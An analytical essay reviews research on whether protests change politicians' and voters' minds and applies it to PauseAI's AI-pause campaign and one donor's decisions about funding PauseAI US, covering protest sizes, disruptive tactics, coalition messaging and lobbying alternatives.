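Politicians may care more about numbers than the public does, because they can learn something from a crowd about how people might vote. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration and varied the protesters' worthiness (roughly, how respectable they seemed), unity, numbers and commitment. The sociologist Charles Tilly had argued that protests draw their power from these four features.

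The number of protesters and their unity influenced the politicians most. These two features affected how important the politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. The politicians' existing views also mattered a great deal, but Wouters and Walgrave found no evidence that those views changed how the politicians responded to the protest's features.

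This is a real experiment, so it avoids the problem of protests being larger where a cause is already popular. The result is mixed for small protests. A crowd of 50 does badly on numbers, but it can agree on a single demand, which large coalitions often find difficult. The experiment also measured politicians' intentions rather than their votes in parliament, and it guaranteed that they saw the protest, whereas in practice they may never hear about a small one. It compared bigger crowds with smaller ones, so it doesn't show whether a small protest is better than none.

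In *The Political Power of Protest*, Gillion examined how civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s affected the US Congress and found a small but detectable effect. He also identified features that made a protest more salient to politicians: more than 100 people, a duration of more than a day, an attached political organisation, police presence, arrests, injuries, property damage and deaths.

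A peaceful afternoon protest by 50 members of an advocacy group would have one or perhaps two of these features, which suggests that it would attract little notice in Congress. However, 100 people is not a hard threshold, since size is only one of several features. Protests can also attract notice without winning support. Violence made protests more noticeable to legislators, but Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s lost the Democrats votes among white voters. Gillion's evidence is also observational, so issues that were already rising on the political agenda may have attracted both larger protests and more attention from Congress.

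### Do small protests lead to large ones?

A small protest that changes nobody's mind could still be worthwhile if it helps to build a large one. A protest organiser argued on the forum LessWrong that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that the risk of backfire is too small to make trying worse than not trying.

A critic replied that small protests could damage the cause, because most people might first hear about the risk of human extinction from AI through "those crazy fringe protestors" and be harder to persuade later. The critic also argued that a protest conveys little information, whereas a flyer can link to a detailed explanation. A passer-by cannot tell from a protest whether thoughtful people with expert support are behind it, and an AI company could then fund news articles linking the protesters to vandalism and violence. The critic claimed only that small protests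 might be harmful without the right groundwork, not that all of them are.

The critic asked for evidence that protests like PauseAI's help their cause. The organiser answered that the fear of backfire had no basis. Gethin and Pons's findings support the organiser on this point, but they don't address the worry about first impressions. Voters in 2009 already had opinions about taxes and the Republican Party, so the Tea Party study cannot show what happens when a protest introduces people to an unfamiliar idea.

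Others disputed the claim that small protests are the only route to large ones. One commenter used a chatbot to list large protests that had supposedly happened without small ones first, including Tiananmen Square in 1989, Hong Kong in 2019 and the George Floyd protests in 2020. Another had been involved in protests over internet freedom, related to SOPA, a proposed American anti-piracy law, and over a railway station in Germany that people considered corrupt. This commenter knew some of the core organisers and said that they started with quite big protests, without holding many small ones first, and that the protests grew for about a month and then shrank.

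A further reply pointed out that these movements built on earlier activism. Germany has a long history of mass protests against big infrastructure projects, and an established civil society that organises them. The George Floyd protests are also a doubtful example, because Black Lives Matter activists had been protesting since 2013. The reply acknowledged that AI protests might be able to draw on existing hostility to technology companies in the same way.

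The examples are enough to reject the claim that small protests are always necessary, but not the weaker claim that they help by giving organisers practice and a list of people to call when an event suddenly makes the public care. Fridays for Future grew from one Swedish schoolgirl's strike outside parliament in 2018, so growth from almost nothing is possible. A list of successful movements can't show how likely such growth is. Estimating that would require taking a sample of small protest groups, including forgotten ones, and counting how many grew.

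Holly Elmore's case for PauseAI US's protests depends less on future growth. She regards protests as a form of discussion and persuasion, like writing or giving interviews. Turning up shows commitment because it is hard to get people to do it, and she considers that important for building a movement even when the protest is small. This fits Tilly's list, which separates commitment from numbers, but commitment was not one of the two most persuasive features in the Belgian experiment.

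### European protests against genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is a possible precedent for stopping a technology through protest. *Go Mobilize?*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws lessons for AI, credits the protests with a de facto moratorium on the crops in the late 1990s. The protests succeeded without a clear "warning shot", meaning an accident that demonstrates the danger. The biotechnology industry also probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending at the time of the study, though *Go Mobilize?* warns that this could change quickly.

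The study gives two further reasons for optimism about AI protests. First, polls show substantial and stable public concern about extinction risk from AI, along with support for a pause. If those polls are right, the protests' aims may be closer to the Overton window than the size of the crowds suggests. Second, the study concludes that small protests can work because AI protests have received outsized media coverage. This coverage is evidence that small protests can get attention, which the Vox research also supports, but it isn't evidence that the attention changes votes or laws.

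The GM case is useful because it involved an actual change in policy, but it is a single case, and the study's readers know about it because the campaign won. Europeans had other reasons to distrust food regulators, including the mad cow disease crisis of 1996, which may have drawn people to the protests and made governments cautious. In the United States, farmers were rapidly adopting GM crops during the same years. Some European activists also destroyed trial crops, so it is hard to know how much peaceful protest contributed to the result. Elmore herself doubts that anyone can control for enough variables with so few historical examples. She also thinks this kind of analysis defines success too narrowly, since a protest can widen the range of acceptable ideas without achieving its stated demand.

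## What Dickens concluded for PauseAI and its donors

PauseAI is an international network of volunteer groups that has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in the development of the most capable AI systems. It wants a treaty under which an international agency would decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems. Its members hold protests, write to politicians, hand out flyers and give talks. PauseAI US, which received most of the money Dickens gave, has the same goal but operates independently of the other national groups. It has a small paid staff, including a lobbyist.

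### How large AI protests are now

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen.

In San Francisco, a campaign called Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if all the others do. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that roughly 150 people attended the campaign's spring march. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes a crowd in the "low hundreds" at a march on 11 July.

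Protests became more frequent in the autumn. On 17 September, Torrez (2026) reported another rally by the same campaign, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described a gathering outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) reported the largest turnout, around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November. Hundreds more marched in London on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

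PauseAI UK said in 2026 that its protests had been doubling in size about every seven months. Growth from 300 to 1,000 between February and November would mean doubling about every five months. But the two crowds may not be comparable. PauseAI UK believes only half of the February marchers came for PauseAI, and one person who was there thought it was closer to a quarter. Joseph Miller, the group's director, has warned against taking the seven-month figure seriously.

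A crowd of 1,000 is still tiny compared with the national turnout of the Tea Party rallies. The AI protest closest in form to those Dickens studied took place on 20 October 2026. It was nationwide and included a rally at OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. The protest suits the rainfall method because it was held in many places on one day, two weeks before an election. If enough people took part, researchers could use it to test whether AI protests change votes.

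### How the reviews affected Dickens's donations

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests how well different messages about AI risk persuade people. He had long suspected that people protest mainly because it is fun and makes them feel useful. He found Social Change Lab's report a bit more convincing than he expected, but he didn't trust sociology research in general.

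Dickens chose PauseAI mostly because so few others funded it. He thought lobbying policymakers would probably achieve more than campaigning among the public if both had equal funding (60% credence). But protests received almost no money, and institutional funders disliked them, so a small donor could make more difference by funding them.

A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens listed the value of peaceful protests among the beliefs he had become more confident in. He planned to donate $40,000, all of it to PauseAI US. In 2024 he had planned to donate the same total, with $30,000 going to PauseAI US. The increase came after three reviews of the evidence, but it was partly because he was less sure about the AI Safety and Governance Fund's new project than its old one.

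He gave three reasons for choosing PauseAI US:

- Someone should be organising protests, and the only other American group he knew of that did so was Stop AI, about which he had concerns.
- Someone should be running letter-writing campaigns about AI laws, and he believed nobody else was.
- The group was small and had no support from grantmakers.

Only the first reason depends on whether protests work. Dickens thought the letters might be the most important thing the group does. In May 2025 it organised a campaign asking members of Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He did not list protests among his favourite interventions, and he counted their lack of visible results over the previous year as weak evidence against them.

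Even the first reason depends less on the natural experiments than it seems to. Dickens wrote in a footnote that most of the expected value of protests comes from a small chance that they grow a lot, either through their own momentum or because some event alarms the public. The natural experiments measured how nationwide protests affected votes and opinions, not how often small movements become nationwide ones. They were still a useful check, because if they had shown that large protests backfire, the chance of growth would have been a reason not to donate.

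The donation also depends on wanting a moratorium. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He puts the risk of extinction at around 50%, and says that advocating a ban is a bad plan but less bad than the others he has heard. In 2024 he built a rough model in which policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical safety research. The ratio passed 1,000 with more pessimistic inputs, but fell below one if researchers had close to an even chance of solving the technical problem without government help. He acknowledged that the numbers were made up and that he had chosen policy before building the model. Good evidence that protests work wouldn't be enough to justify the donation to someone who disagrees with him about the technical problem.

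Dickens published *Where I Am Donating in 2026* on 16 November 2026. He opens it by saying he didn't want to spend 200 hours on the decision, as he had the year before. He still favoured a pause that August, but in September he warned, in the title of a post listed in Philosophical Multicore, that people would probably end a pause too soon and everyone would die. If he is right, winning a pause is worth much less unless the agreement also settles who can end it and on what conditions. PauseAI's proposed agency is an attempt to settle both.

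### Disruptive and violent protest

The third review left Dickens about as unsure whether disruptive protests work as he had been before. He said he had gone from not having looked at the evidence to having looked and found it mixed.

In an online discussion, Dickens gave 90% credence to the claim that peaceful protests work, 80% to the claim that violent protests probably don't, and 40% to the claim that violent protests backfire. Wasow's study of the 1960s supports this.

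One participant thought these numbers were too high for such thin data. Dickens replied that 80% or 90% is enough to act on but is not high confidence for a scientific question. For example, he said a single perfectly conducted study with a p-value of 0.049 should shift someone's odds by about five to one, or from 50% to roughly 80%. (The likelihood ratio he used in his April review would give about seven to one.) He admitted that he did not have a good sense of how much to discount real studies for their flaws.

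Another participant suggested that a movement could avoid losing sympathy if it had a large official wing that disavowed violence. Dickens knew of no decent direct evidence on movements that mix violent and nonviolent protests. He guessed that a purely nonviolent movement would do best.

For AI, the practical choice is between PauseAI's permitted marches and Stop AI's blockades. Stop AI, which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls the most radical of the groups, has blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. These blockades aren't riots, so Wasow's result is weak evidence about their effects. In 2024 Dickens thought such tactics might be especially effective but might also reduce public support. He was unimpressed by an interview in which Stop AI's founders said they blocked the office to stop people building AI, then said they blocked traffic to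 raise awareness.

By 2025 Dickens thought the office blockades were morally justified but still saw no sign that they were particularly effective. If the evidence is ambiguous, it makes sense for a donor who also funds PauseAI not to fund the blockades, because the public may not distinguish PauseAI from the group behind them, and a backlash against one could hurt both.

### Elmore's response

Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, told Dickens that his review would not have changed her mind much whether it had found no effect or a huge one. She knew this could look like resisting evidence, but she trusted her own understanding of protests more than the studies, which she thought "should only tweak it". She compared the question to asking whether persuasive writing works. People know from experience that some writing has changed their minds, though the evidence that writing in general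 achieves its aims might be thin. She could not learn from a study exactly what to write, or how to run a protest. She added that she may have emphasised protests too much and done too little to make them grow.

Dickens answered that the studies do contain one practical lesson, that nonviolence works better than violence. He acknowledged that PauseAI US was already nonviolent.

Elmore is right that an organiser can learn little from these studies, since they don't show which slogan to use, where to march or whom to invite to speak. An average effect is more useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for protests at all. But if no plausible result would have changed Elmore's view much, a donor can't treat her confidence as further evidence that protests work.

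### The risk of a serious mistake

A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, who was also seeking funders for another project, called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative, especially PauseAI US". The commenter had helped the group and found some of its work exciting, but thought it couldn't avoid actions that might one day backfire badly. The commenter also accused it of being willing to deceive people.

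Dickens's average can't rule out the first problem. Suppose 19 protests in 20 gain one unit of support and the other loses 30. Protests would then do harm on average, but someone who studied ten of them at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing only gains. Dickens's headline estimate comes from two movements that both drew large crowds nationwide, so it probably leaves out groups that discredited themselves early.

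Dickens has to rely on his impressions of the people involved, rather than the research on protests, for reasons to prefer PauseAI US to its rivals. He thought PauseAI's leaders had been thoughtful about whether and when protests work, and he trusted groups that say openly that extinction is their main concern. Other policy groups' work can backfire too, and he believed a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse.

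### Goodwill inside AI companies

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different risk in the comments on the 2024 post. He suggested that survival might depend on how much of its computing power a company like OpenAI devotes to safety research at a critical moment. If activism makes executives associate safety with a hated political enemy, they may devote less, and a few new laws might not make up for the loss. He leaned towards supporting activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it uses up, and towards preparing for a later campaign when the danger is more obvious.

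The exchange made Dickens more uncertain. But he thought the argument required several strong assumptions: that making AI safe is basically easy, that progress will be gradual, and that company leaders are open to persuasion. In the post, he had pointed out that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and that the heads of the safety team later complained they never got it. He told Alexander that he didn't expect pause protests to work and was just trying to pick the least bad plan.

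Some demands may lose protesters little goodwill. The July marchers visited Anthropic, whose Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sloan noticed that this is close to Stop the AI Race's demand. The similarity suggests that a company can hear a demand for a conditional pause without treating the protesters as enemies, though it doesn't show that protests influenced Anthropic.

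### Mixed messages at the London march

Some people who joined the February march because they feared extinction left unsure what they had supported. The march's stated aim was to get the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle. One first-time protester heard speeches about monopolies, nuclear-powered data centres and threats to children, and felt it was mostly a generic protest against big technology companies. At the discussion afterwards, half of this person's table was mainly worried about extinction, but the summary listed it as the first of many concerns. Another table reported that everyone could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The protester still felt positive about PauseAI but would probably avoid future marches it organised with the same kinds of groups.

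A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was mainly for the public, journalists and politicians, and that cooperation had increased turnout while diluting the message very little. PauseAI UK thinks worrying about jobs or autonomous weapons can lead people to worry about extinction. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, which was to "slow down".

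That shared conclusion is less firm than it sounds. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug's page advertising the December march, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight, but does not mention extinction or a pause. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment with Belgian politicians, numbers and unity mattered most, and a coalition like this one may gain numbers by giving up some unity.

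The San Francisco marches had a narrower demand, which brought in some people who would otherwise have stayed away, such as Sloan, who would not have joined a march against AI in general. The spring march also attracted people who expect AI to kill everyone but had mostly not attended earlier protests, including PauseAI's. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* attributes this to timing and branding, and adds that nearly everyone came because they knew someone who was going. A single demand may therefore suit a movement that is still growing through personal connections, while a coalition may reach more strangers.

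### A lobby group or a mass movement

PauseAI UK has described two ways it might succeed. In one, it becomes a special interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Every MP has 20 of them in their constituency, writing and asking for meetings whenever Parliament deals with AI. (With 650 MPs, that would take 13,000 volunteers.) In the other, its protests keep doubling until an AI disaster alarms the public. A million people then march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

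The group is far from either. In 2026 Miller counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who came to events fairly reliably. He gave the group a 20% chance at current funding of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms the world, and about a 50% chance with ten staff.

Lobbying has produced more results so far. More than 60 British politicians signed the group's open letter criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, and one MP has proposed an amendment that PauseAI UK drafted. However, its film screening in Parliament drew only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

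Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers of Stop the AI Race, questioned the mass-movement story because even if protests kept doubling every seven months, they would reach only about 10,000 people by early 2029. He multiplied a 50% chance of continued doubling by a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond, which gives 0.5%. Miller objected that a disaster would itself make the government much more likely to respond, and put the chance of a disaster at about 30%. With that figure and a 50% chance of a response, the result would be 7.5%. The fifteenfold difference comes entirely from guesses about how likely a disaster and a government response are. The natural experiments don't show how likely either is, though they do offer some evidence that a mass protest would have an effect once it happened.

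### Whether money does more elsewhere

Dickens prefers political advocacy to protests in the abstract. He chose protests partly because most information about lobbying comes from lobbyists, whom he doesn't trust to evaluate themselves honestly. This is a reason to be uncertain about lobbying, but not to think it does less good. He was also constrained because most of his charitable money is in a fund that can't support political groups. He therefore couldn't use it for ControlAI, which lobbies for a pause and was tentatively his favourite of the groups the fund couldn't support.

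In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations, up to $1.3 million, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants to halt frontier AI development. Dickens mentioned this option for other donors but didn't weigh it against PauseAI US. If the fund would not otherwise have given the matching money to something equally good, a dollar spent by PauseAI US would have to do more than twice as much good as a dollar spent by the institute for PauseAI US to be the better choice.

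It is also unclear how much a donation increases the size of protests. PauseAI UK expects to grow mainly because of progress in AI, in which case the crowds might grow without extra money. But Miller said that attendance always correlates strongly with the work put into organising, and blamed one unusually small protest in February 2025 on having been too busy to prepare. If he is right, paying for another organiser could make a noticeable difference, at least while the groups are this small.
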